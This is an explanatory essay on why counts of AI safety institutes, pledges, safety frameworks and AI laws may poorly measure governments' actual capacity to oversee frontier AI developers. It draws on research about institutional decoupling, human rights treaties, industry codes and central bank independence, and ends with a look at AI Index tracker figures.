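# Counting AI safety institutes and pledges: does it measure real oversight capacity?

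## What is counted, and what is oversight capacity?

Since 2023, governments and companies have set up new institutions and made new promises about advanced AI. People who follow the field often summarize these by counting the countries with an AI safety institute, the companies that have signed a commitment, or the laws passed. Each item adds one to the count, whatever its size or strength. Readers usually want to learn from these counts how much oversight capacity exists, which is harder to determine. Oversight capacity is the ability of a body outside an AI developer to find out what the developer's systems and practices are, judge the risk, and get changes made. A count can rise while this capacity stays the same, as when a country opens an AI safety institute but no additional models are tested.

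In a recent case, Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" beginning, built around existing capacities at the country's cybersecurity authority and its network regulator, with the scope of the mandate, the legal form and the location still open. In early August a ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed that this nucleus was operating, and the formal announcement came on 31 August. Someone counting institutes could reasonably add Germany at any of these dates, or wait for its first published test. The count would rise by one in each case, so a reader can learn very little from it about what the institute can do.

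### Five counts, from Bletchley to Seoul

People usually count institutes, announced evaluations, pledges, safety frameworks and laws. Most of these took their present shape around two summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Both dealt with frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks, whatever its official name. The first was British and grew out of a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that the UK government announced in April 2023. By the Bletchley summit that November, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding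 the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The UK government made this lack of powers explicit from the start, telling Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

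Beyond that core, it is less clear what counts as an institute. Araujo and colleagues also list the EU's AI Office, which regulates the EU's whole AI market, because it also evaluates general-purpose models and deals with the institutes as a partner. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre. The broadest official description is in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which governments commended institutions that facilitate safety research, testing "and/or" the development of guidance. A body that writes guidance but never works with a model would fit that wording. The Centre for Future Generations observed in *The AI Safety Institute Network* that how each institute should function is left to each member to interpret.

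An institute's mission can also change while the number of institutes stays the same. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on national security and competitiveness, according to Wählisch (2026) in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. (In October 2026, OpenAI used a newer name, the Center for Advancing Standards and Innovation for Super Intelligence.) In December 2025 the international network of institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained one item on the list throughout. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* offers a partial remedy by separating institutes that operate from those that governments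 have only announced, and from countries that belong to the network without having an institute.

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by an outside body before the model is released. Announced evaluations go back to the Bletchley summit, where governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing models both before and after deployment, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. The terms were soft because governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". An announcement can refer to anything from a completed test of a named model to an intention to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI and NASK, a Polish public research institute, signed an agreement to explore collaboration on AI safety and security. OpenAI disclosed no budget, timetable, initial projects or testing methods, according to *Poland's NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore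 AI Safety Research* in EconoTimes. A tally of announcements would give this agreement the same weight as months of work on a single model.

A pledge is a public voluntary commitment by a company or government, with no legal penalty for breaking it, and a count of signatures doesn't show whether the signatories keep their word. Leading AI companies had made pledges to the White House before Bletchley, but most tallies rely on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* gave the total, 16 companies, in its opening lines. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A newer pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Canada signed in November 2026 along with other governments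 and developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to Nichols (2026) in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Each company that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish a safety framework, so observers could now count frameworks as well as signatures. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. OpenAI had adopted one in 2023, and the signatories' frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the pledge's text as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, companies agree to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and state what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they commit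 not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The EU began designing its AI legislation in 2021, before the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which produced no laws. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a call adds to the count of laws only if a legislature acts on it.

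### Finding out, judging, getting changes made

The three abilities in the definition of oversight capacity form a sequence, and each draws on different resources.

An outside body needs information and model access to oversee a developer. The terms of access include which version of the model testers receive, whether its safeguards are on, how long they can use it, what background information they get, and what they may publish. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) list demanding requirements in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, including the base model (roughly, the model before the developer trains it to behave as a product), the components of the deployed system, data on its effects, and the ability to train the model further to see what that reveals. They also explain why a developer's own account cannot replace this access. Tobacco companies concealed data on their products'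 harms for about fifty years, and AI developers will face similar incentives.

Access to a model helps only if somebody outside the developer knows it exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of computing hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. Without these measures, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials had heard of it.

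To reach a judgement, an oversight body needs technical staff, computing power, money and time. Standard tests are cheap to repeat but easy to game. Anderljung and colleagues compare them to the emissions tests that Volkswagen designed its cars to pass, and ask for testers with a "searching attitude", who try to break a model in ways nobody has listed in advance. Such testers are scarce, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the ability to evaluate frontier models rigorously from outside remains concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a government with substantial public computing power can support independent testing directly, while one that relies on foreign cloud providers is more constrained. Several people who commented on *The California Report on Frontier AI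 Policy* (2025) questioned whether the state government had the technical expertise to regulate AI.

To get changes made, an authority needs the legal power to demand a fix, delay a release or impose a fine. It also needs independence, so that the developer can't soften the findings before anyone acts on them. A developer can soften them considerably if it chooses the testers, pays them, sets their questions or controls what they may report. Anderljung and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company whose auditors failed to report its fraud partly because they lacked independence from its management. A single authority also may not have all the powers it needs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain of control over frontier AI that crosses borders and runs from the model through computing hardware to applications and deployment, with no organisation in charge of the whole.

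An institute without formal powers can still influence a developer, but this depends on what the developer expects the government might do next. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse may face something stricter. They also credit the lack of regulatory powers with keeping the institutes small, expert and out of some political fights.

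### When one link is missing

Suppose a government hires an excellent team of testers, gives them all the computing power they want, and authorises them to block a dangerous release, but the developer declines to show them its new model. The team can read what the developer has published and, after the release, try the product like any customer. Before the release, it cannot test the model, so it has no grounds for blocking it. If the team instead had access to the model but no authority to block it, it could find and report a serious danger, and the developer could still release the model.

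The remaining case, in which an overseer has access and authority but cannot judge what it sees, has a precedent in banking. The Basel II rules on bank capital required international banks to disclose their internal risk models to regulators. The regulators did not have the technical capacity to assess whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the 2008 financial crisis. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) uses the episode to distinguish the banks' compliance from the governing capacity the regulators lacked.

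Unlike a count, which is a sum, oversight capacity behaves more like a product. Suppose each ability is scored from 0 to 1. The team that cannot see the unreleased model scores 0 for finding out, 1 for judging and 1 for getting changes made. Adding the scores gives a respectable 2 out of 3, but multiplying them gives 0, which is closer to the team's real capacity to oversee that model.

This overstates things somewhat. Real scores are rarely zero, because employees leak, users discover problems after release, and a critical public report can shame a company that no regulator has power over. The abilities also affect one another, which simple multiplication misses. Wählisch notes that an institute that relies on a company's cooperation for access may lose that access if it criticises the company too forcefully. A lack of power at the end of the sequence therefore weakens access at the start.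 Anderljung and colleagues describe the same dependence, saying that whoever controls access has a de facto veto over any scrutiny.

One body does not need to have all three abilities. The German plan gives the institute a non-regulatory role and leaves enforcement to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Interest groups in Germany argue that this separation will help developers trust the institute. The design is reasonable if another authority can act on the institute's findings. Wählisch asks which authority in Germany can demand corrective action once the institute finds a serious threat, and when other agencies must step in.

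### Proxy, validity and three different complaints

Oversight capacity is hard to observe from outside, so people use a proxy, an easier measure that stands in for it. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and a precise measure can still have low validity. For example, body temperature is a proxy for infection, but a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree can mislead a doctor, because some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Similarly, a count of AI safety institutes can miss skilled testers who work in an agency with another name, and it can include institutes that have no testers.

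Measures that look more substantial can also fail to show oversight capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* includes national economic capacity, which can fund regulatory staff, but acknowledges that such figures do not show how much a government spends on AI or whether the spending leads to sound policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids confusing laws with capacity by listing them separately from resources, implementation capacity and the ability to test. The validity of a count also depends on what it is used to show. When the UK's AI safety institute (AISI) noted that it had been the first but not the last, and put the number at ten, it was describing governments that take the risks seriously. The count is fairly good evidence of that, but it would be much weaker evidence that each of the ten governments could examine a frontier model.

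People who distrust counts may mean that the counts are useless, incomplete, or misleading. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Counts are useless if they don't help an observer estimate oversight capacity. Researchers can test this by comparing countries, or the same country over several years, to see whether more institutes, pledges or laws go with more testing, better access or more changes by developers. Even a weak correlation would show that counts are not useless. The comparison has to allow for delay, because an institute that tests nothing in its first year may test a great deal in its third.

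A milder criticism is that the count is incomplete. It tracks capacity to some extent but leaves out much of what matters. The evidence for this is the variation among items that each count as one. If one institute has many times the staff, budget or access of another, the count discards most of the information. This loss would matter less if countries ranked in much the same order by count as by these fuller measures.

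The claim that counts mislead is the most serious and the hardest to establish. It requires showing that people who rely on the count end up with worse beliefs or decisions than they would have had without it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny could create "a false sense of security", and Kore and Dhawan report that critics suspect governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation. These concerns justify investigating the claim but don't prove it. Proof would require cases where the count rose while capacity stayed the same or fell, and evidence that the number reassured someone, such as a minister who cited it when declining to legislate or an investor who took a signature for a safeguard. It would also require a judgment about what those people would have done otherwise, which is rarely on record. Harm is most likely to come from counts that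 are partly valid, because people trust them more than counts they know to be useless.

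## Why can a count rise when capacity does not?

The number of AI safety institutes can double with little change in their combined capacity, because institutes differ in size and a count weights them equally. Suppose five countries have institutes with 60, 25, 15, 12 and 8 technical staff, 120 in total. If five more countries open institutes with two or three technical staff each, adding 12 people, the number of institutes doubles but the total staff grows by only 10%.

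| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes | 5 | 10 | +100% |
| Technical staff | 120 | 132 | +10% |
| Average staff per institute | 24 | 13.2 | −45% |
| Testing teams of ten | 10 | 10 | none |

The last row assumes that a thorough test of a frontier model takes ten people working together in one institute. On that assumption, the four largest institutes can form ten teams (six, two, one and one), and the new institutes can form none. The 12 new people could form one more team if they all worked in one institute, but they are spread across five. Total staff therefore also overstates the gain in capacity, though by much less than the number of institutes does.

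Total staff is the number of institutes multiplied by their average size. In the example, the number doubled while the average fell to 55% of its earlier level, so total staff rose by only 10% (2 × 0.55 = 1.1). A rising count is good evidence of rising capacity when the new items are about as large as the old ones. There is some reason to expect newer institutes to be smaller, since the governments with the most money and expertise are likely to move first, although a wealthy latecomer could break the pattern. A count also doesn't reflect staff losses at existing institutes. If the largest institute lost 20 people while the five small ones opened, the count would still double, but total staff would fall to 112, below where it started.

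Pledges and laws vary more in strength than in size, but each also counts as one. A promise to publish a policy adds as much to a count of pledges as a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

### Founding a body before paying for it

A government can create an institute with a decision and an announcement. To give the institute any oversight capacity, the government must also find a budget, hire scarce specialists, buy computing power and negotiate access to models. Any of these steps may take years or never happen. When a government assembles an institute from existing agencies, as Germany did at first with its "virtual" institute, the institute may add no new staff when it is first counted.

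Development economists have described the same problem in poor countries. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a courthouse and jail that an international mission built in the Solomon Islands, for millions of dollars, after violent unrest in the early 2000s. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates seldom visited, and officials were paid only when funds were available. Donors had paid for the parts of a justice system that are easy to see and count.

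An institute with little to show may just be young, but early weakness can become permanent. Pritchett and his co-authors call it "premature load bearing" when a new organisation has to perform complex tasks before it is able to. An AI institute with three specialists that has to advise ministers, attend international meetings, write guidance and evaluate models may do all of these badly, and then struggle to justify a larger budget.

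### Decoupling

Some organisations have staff and money, yet their official structure has little connection with their daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. Meyer and Rowan introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) to explain why formal bureaucracy spreads even where it does little to coordinate work.

Meyer and Rowan observe that societies come to regard certain departments, programmes and professions as the proper way to handle a problem. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve its work. But general official rules often conflict with the needs of particular cases. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit a particular class. If managers inspected the work closely, they would put these conflicts on record and damage the organisation's standing. It is safer for them to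 leave the official structure in place, let professionals get on with the work, and collect little information on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates.

Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments often accept credentials at face value, because relying on official categories gives them more certainty than inspecting would. Anyone who counts institutes similarly takes the category "AI safety institute" as evidence of the activity. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same field to look alike on paper but differ widely in practice. If they are right, readers can learn little about the practice from a count of formal structures.

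They also expected decoupling to be worst where results are hard to judge. Customers can see whether a factory's products work, so a factory can't survive on appearances for long. The work of schools, research units and government offices is much harder to judge. AI oversight is probably more like a school than a factory in this respect. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible follows, outsiders can't readily tell whether the testing was good, the model was harmless anyway, or everyone was lucky.

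Decoupling does not have to involve fraud, and Meyer and Rowan were careful not to equate the two. Staff who believe in an organisation's official purpose often work around its rules to make things succeed. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. An institute whose daily work doesn't match its charter could be doing less than the charter promises, or something more useful.

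### Copying the form of a capable institution

Pritchett and colleagues extended this idea from organisations to states. Their term "isomorphic mimicry" describes governments that keep their legitimacy by copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, without the function. A government department can earn legitimacy by showing results or by saying it follows international best practice. If funders and superiors accept both equally, copying is the sensible choice for the department's leaders, since results are slower and less certain. A later chapter, also called *Looking like a state* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017), describes a situation in which "looks like" substitutes for "does".

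Mozambique's public finances are a clear example because assessors scored form and practice separately. The country had rewritten its budget laws and introduced a state-of-the-art information system. It scored higher on the standard donor assessment than every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B on indicators of changes in law and form, and a C on indicators of implementation. Ministry officials complained that the new system required management skills they didn't have and that nobody had asked them what they needed. The one-grade gap is modest, and Pritchett and colleagues call the country's progress impressive. The gap suggests that a measure of form can be partly accurate and still overstate capacity.

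Rural schools in India are a starker case. A 1996 survey in selected states found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the government launched a national programme that paid for buildings, more teachers, training and better teaching methods. Enrolment rose, many buildings improved, and many people judged the programme a success on those measures. When the survey team returned in 2008, its preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48%. A separate national study found no systematic improvement in children's basic reading and mathematics.

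To see how widespread such stagnation is, Pritchett and his co-authors calculated how long countries would need to reach Singapore's level of state capability at their average pace since independence. On one index, rescaled so that Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar stood at 2.5 sixty years after independence. It had therefore gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and at that rate the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. For the 15 weakest countries, averaged over three indices, the figure was 672 years. These numbers make it hard to argue that decades of reform programmes in these countries had built much capability, though they are not forecasts and the underlying scores rest on subjective ratings.

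Copying is sometimes the right thing to do. The paper's example is effective low-cost vaccines, which every country should adopt without reinventing them. Copying fails mostly in work that requires trained people to make many decisions on the spot. AI oversight involves both kinds of work. One institute can run another's test software almost unchanged, but it can't copy the judgement needed to notice that a model is behaving strangely, or the working relationship needed to persuade a developer to fix it.

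Institutions with an unfamiliar form can also produce good results. Dutch pupils perform at or slightly above the average for rich countries in a system that pays for them to attend schools of their choice, without the large central service that runs schools elsewhere. An observer who looks only for the standard form will miss such systems.

### Goodhart's law

The explanations so far don't depend on anyone caring about the count itself. Once people do care, the count may become a worse measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) credits the economist Charles Goodhart with observing that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, gave the idea its best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted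 in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*).

At first, the number of institutes might rise with the amount of testing, because governments set them up to test models. Once summit hosts, journalists and the people who compile rankings start to praise countries for having an institute, a government that wants the praise but not the expense can open a very small one. That praise would weaken the link between the number of institutes and the amount of testing.

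If Goodhart's law is at work, institutes founded after the praise began should be weaker than earlier ones, even among countries of similar wealth and expertise. Differences in size alone do not predict this. If later institutes are weaker only because their countries are poorer, the gap should disappear when similar countries are compared. The comparison is hard to run with so few institutes, and a government's motives are hard to establish from outside, so Goodhart's law is better treated here as a risk than as a finding.

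### Who signs, and what signing changes

Researchers have used the longer records of older fields to check whether formal commitments go with better behaviour. When they do, it may be because those who already behave well are more likely to sign, which researchers call selection, or because signing changes behaviour.

Whether it matters that signing a pledge changes behavior depends on what the reader wants from the count. Suppose only careful AI companies sign a pledge, and signing changes nothing they do. A regulator could then use the list of signatories to identify careful companies. But a campaign to get more companies to sign would change no company's behavior, and it would make the list less reliable, because the new signatories would not be careful. The least careful companies may also be the most likely to sign, if they have the most to gain from looking respectable.

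### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are the best-studied case. Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) uses data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. She first compared average scores for years when a country had ratified a treaty with those for years when it had not. Lower scores are better on all her scales.

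| Hathaway's averages | Ratified | Not ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide (0 to 5) | 0.074 | 0.093 |
| Torture (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Unfair trials (1 to 4) | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Restrictions on civil liberty (1 to 7) | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Men in parliament | 91% | 93% |

Countries that ratified these worldwide treaties did better on every measure, although the difference for torture was tiny. Regional treaties often showed the reverse. Members of the American Torture Convention averaged worse on the torture scale, at 3.26, than countries in the same regional organisation that had not ratified it, at 2.96. Ratification rates were consistently above 30% even among the countries with the worst records.

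These averages mix the effect of ratification with existing differences between countries that ratify and those that don't. To separate them, Hathaway used a statistical model to predict each country's score from its earlier record, wealth, democracy, wars, population and other characteristics, then tested whether including ratification improved the prediction. She ran ten versions for the worldwide treaties and their optional provisions. In eight, ratification made no statistically significant difference. In the other two, for the genocide and torture conventions, it was associated with worse scores than expected. Neither result was robust, since the genocide result held only when the model allowed for fixed differences between countries, and the torture result only when it did not. Hathaway did find signs that ratification is associated with better practices in full democracies.

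Her explanation is that a treaty both binds a country and lets it declare a position. Where monitoring is weak and outside pressure is strong, governments get credit for the declaration whether or not they act on it, and may face less pressure to change. She contrasts this with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions, where information on compliance is easy to get and earlier research found a substantial effect. She also lists two other explanations for her results: countries with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders may know more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

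In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) counted how many of six core treaties each of 153 states had ratified between 1976 and 1999, and compared the count with a five-point scale of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. Even a perfect score can be uninformative. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, yet its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

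In their main model, fitted to 2,058 observations, the treaty count had a coefficient of −0.069. Higher values on their scale mean less repression, so states with more ratifications had worse records after allowing for earlier repression, wealth, trade, democracy, population and links to international campaigning organisations. They calculated that an average autocracy with no such links had a 32% chance of practising widespread repression if it had ratified none of the six treaties and a 46% chance if it had ratified all of them. For a democracy the figures were 21% and 33%. They called the pattern "radical decoupling" and suggested that governments sometimes use ratification as a shield, but acknowledged that they could not tell from their data whether this was happening or the treaties were failing to stop abuses that were already getting worse.

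Strong links with campaigning organisations, by contrast, were associated with less repression. Among autocracies that had ratified all six treaties, such links reduced the chance of widespread repression from 46% to 37%. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui conclude that activists can use even an empty promise against the government that made it, because the treaty gives them an agreed standard to cite. A commitment with no direct effect may therefore still help others apply pressure.

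Even so, the negative result is weaker than it looks. Adding a single adjustment for the years after the Cold War shrank the coefficient to −0.043. Adjusting for every year separately reduced it to −0.034, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This kind of adjustment removes whatever changed for all countries at once, which may include how hard the monitors were looking.

*The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2017) argues that ratifying human rights treaties appeared to go with more repression because monitoring had become stricter. The scales of repression come from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. The Journalist's Resource, summarising an earlier paper by Fariss, explains that over time the monitors searched harder, in more places, and classified more acts as abuse. As a hypothetical example, if the true number of torture cases fell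 from 100 to 80 while the share that monitors detected rose from 30% to 60%, the recorded number would rise from 30 to 48. Because ratifications rose over the same decades, they would appear to go with more torture when there was less. After correcting for the changing standard, Fariss found that countries which ratify treaties respect human rights more.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui looked for this kind of bias. They picked 15 states at random and compared what the State Department wrote about torture in each state three years before it ratified the torture convention, in the year it ratified, and three years after. They saw no systematic change. Yet in their figures, the passages on torture were longer after ratification than before in 11 of the 14 states that had ratified, and the average length more than doubled. They attribute length mainly to the severity of the abuse. But Fariss's explanation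 also predicts longer reports, so the check does little to rule it out.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) combines statistics with case studies and finds that ratification leads to better practices on average. She attributes this more to people inside the country who have a stake in the rights concerned than to pressure from the United Nations or other states. Fariss's correlation does not establish such an effect, since his earlier paper allowed that countries that protect rights may be more likely to ratify, that the treaty may help, or both.

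The claim that treaties generally make abuses worse now looks doubtful, because it depends on data whose standards probably became stricter over time. The milder claim has held up better: the number of treaties a country has ratified is a poor guide to how it treats its people. Guatemala's perfect score doesn't depend on a regression, and many similar cases could exist even if countries that ratify more treaties treat their people better on average.

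### The chemical industry's code

The US chemical manufacturers' association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As a condition of membership, companies had to commit to the code's principles on pollution, safety and openness, so a count of signatories would have shown full participation. But in its early years, the code had no independent inspections and no real penalty for members that ignored it.

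King and Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, so a signature was not a sign of faster improvement. The finding doesn't prove that the code slowed members down, because the firms that joined may have differed from the others from the start.

### Central bank independence

A treaty or an industry code is a promise about the signatory's own conduct. An AI safety institute is more like a central bank, in that it is a public body that needs to do technical work without political interference. Many economists believe that a central bank keeps inflation lower if politicians can't order it to print money before an election, so researchers wanted to measure how independent each bank was. The law was the obvious place to look.

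Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They looked at who decides monetary policy, how governments appoint and dismiss the governor, what goals the law sets, and how much the bank may lend to the government. They also collected evidence on practice, including how often the governor changed and, for 23 countries, specialists' answers to a questionnaire. Turnover matters because a legal guarantee of a long term means little if every new finance minister brings in a new governor.

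In industrial countries, greater legal independence of the central bank was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries it was not, but the turnover of central bank governors helped explain inflation there. The legal measure was therefore close to useless in developing countries, presumably because governments differ in how closely they follow their own laws.

Low turnover among central bank governors doesn't prove independence, because a governor who does whatever the president wants may stay for twenty years. High inflation can also get a governor fired, so turnover can be a result of inflation as well as a cause. Still, turnover data was easy to collect, hard to fake and closer to practice than the statute. The obvious equivalent for AI is director turnover at government institutes such as the US centre, which would need the same caution.

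### How far the older cases apply to AI

A count of unequal items can rise when their total capacity does not, and this is as true of AI as of treaties or banks. The lesson about monitoring also applies fairly well to AI pledges. Signatories of a human rights treaty or of the early Responsible Care code could get credit for signing while outsiders had trouble checking what they did, and companies that sign AI pledges are often in the same position. Where somebody can check, as with the currency rule that Hathaway mentions, there is better reason to expect a commitment to change behaviour.

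AI has no data comparable to Hathaway's, which covered 166 countries over nearly four decades. AI safety institutes have existed only since 2023, and the Seoul pledge began with 16 companies. When most of the leading developers sign the same pledge within months, few similar companies remain to show what would have happened without signing. No statistical method can make up for that, so researchers will have to rely on before-and-after comparisons and close study of individual cases. These methods are worse at separating a pledge's effect from differences in who signs, but better at showing how a change came about.

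The older studies also had an outcome to compare with the formal measure. Inflation figures are published, and US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic releases. Without those reports, researchers would have found it hard to compare members of the code with other firms. AI has no agreed measure of how well outside bodies oversee developers, and developers hold much of the relevant information. A disclosure rule may therefore be the first step toward testing the counts.

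Anyone who builds such a measure could face the problem Fariss corrected for. If institutes get better at testing, they will find more dangerous behaviour in models, and companies will seem to be getting worse even if they are improving. A tally of reported problems would then be as misleading as a tally of institutes, but in the opposite direction. To avoid this, analysts would need to record how hard the testers looked each year as well as what they found.

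Pledges may work better in AI than in human rights, because there are few leading AI developers and the press, their own employees and rival companies watch them closely. The human rights studies cover well over a hundred governments, many of them closed to journalists and campaigners. If Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui are right that outside activists can use an empty promise to extract real changes, a small and closely watched industry is a good place for this to happen. Somebody outside the company would still have to learn that it had broken the promise.

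## What do AI governance trackers measure?

Most people who quote a number of AI laws, strategies or institutes get it from a tracker, which is a report or database that collects the same facts about many countries. One of the best known is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The current edition, *AI Index Report 2026*, counts laws, regulations, national strategies, safety institutes and witnesses at congressional hearings. Stanford HAI attaches sensible warnings to several of these numbers, but people can easily repeat a number without its warning.

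### Laws in the G20

The United States passed 25 AI-related laws from 2016 to 2025, more than any other G20 country, according to the AI Index. South Korea passed 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9. The data come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of changes in digital policy. The compilers search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", run an AI-based analysis of the legal texts, and check by hand (Our World in Data, 2026, *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016*). They include only enacted laws and count each one once, however many AI provisions it contains.

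Stanford HAI acknowledges that this rule may understate the amount of policymaking, because a large bill with several sections on AI counts only once. It also warns that volume is "not a measure of significance", since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

The laws counted by the AI Index vary widely. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Japan's AI law promotes AI research and use and creates a headquarters, led by the prime minister, to coordinate policy. As the AI Index describes them, neither law would let a government examine a frontier model before its release. The chart has no entry for the European Union, although it is a G20 member, so the ranking leaves out the EU's AI Act. That law gives the EU's AI Office enforcement powers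 and is probably more relevant to frontier models than most of the laws in the count.

China appears in the chart with one law, the same number as Argentina, Canada and India. The chart counts only statutes, so it omits rules issued by regulators, even though companies have to obey them. For example, the AI Index's own timeline for March 2025 includes final rules from Chinese regulators that require clear labels on AI-generated content. The gap between 25 laws in the United States and one in China therefore partly reflects which part of the government writes the rules.

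For the United States alone, the AI Index also counts federal regulations, including executive orders. It found 58 in 2025, up from one in 2016. At least two of the 58 were meant to reduce regulation: a January order told agencies to suspend or rescind actions that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and a December order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The count also includes an export-control rule on advanced chips and models, which the Trump administration rescinded that May after about four months.

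The count of congressional witnesses measures attention, and it has a similar weakness. The number of witnesses at AI-related hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%, while government's share fell from 35% to 10% and universities' share from 26% to 15%. Congress is hearing much more about AI, but a larger share of the testimony comes from companies it might regulate.

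### Montana, Texas and Colorado

American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. California has passed 62 since 2016, more than twice as many as any other state, and Missouri and Rhode Island have passed none. The counting method is simpler than for the G20. Stanford HAI searched the legislative websites of all 50 states and counted a bill if its final text included the phrase "artificial intelligence". This method is consistent, but it misses laws that regulate the same systems under another name, and Stanford HAI thinks it probably captures only part of state policy. Laws that reduce or postpone oversight also count the same as laws that increase it.

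Montana's "right to compute" act, which became law in April 2025, mostly limits what government can do. It protects the right to own and use computing resources, including AI tools, for lawful purposes. Any government restriction on that right, including a state agency's restriction on a dangerous model, has to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. But the act also adds some oversight, because anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy and a way for humans to override the system. A tracker would have trouble scoring this mix, even if it subtracted one for each law that weakens oversight.

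Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act took effect in January 2026. Supporters promoted it as the most comprehensive AI legislation yet, but lawmakers removed most of the obligations on private companies before passing it. The final version focuses on uses such as manipulating people's behaviour and producing child sexual abuse material. Either version would have added one to a count of AI laws. The AI Index's timeline describes the act as setting "strict rules for high-impact AI", and only a later passage explains how much lawmakers had cut.

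Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It was one of the first state laws against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. The state planned to apply it from February 2026 but then postponed it to 30 June. The AI Index, published in April 2026, calls the act a case study in how hard broad AI laws are to put into practice. Its account ends with this delay, and the situation has changed since then.

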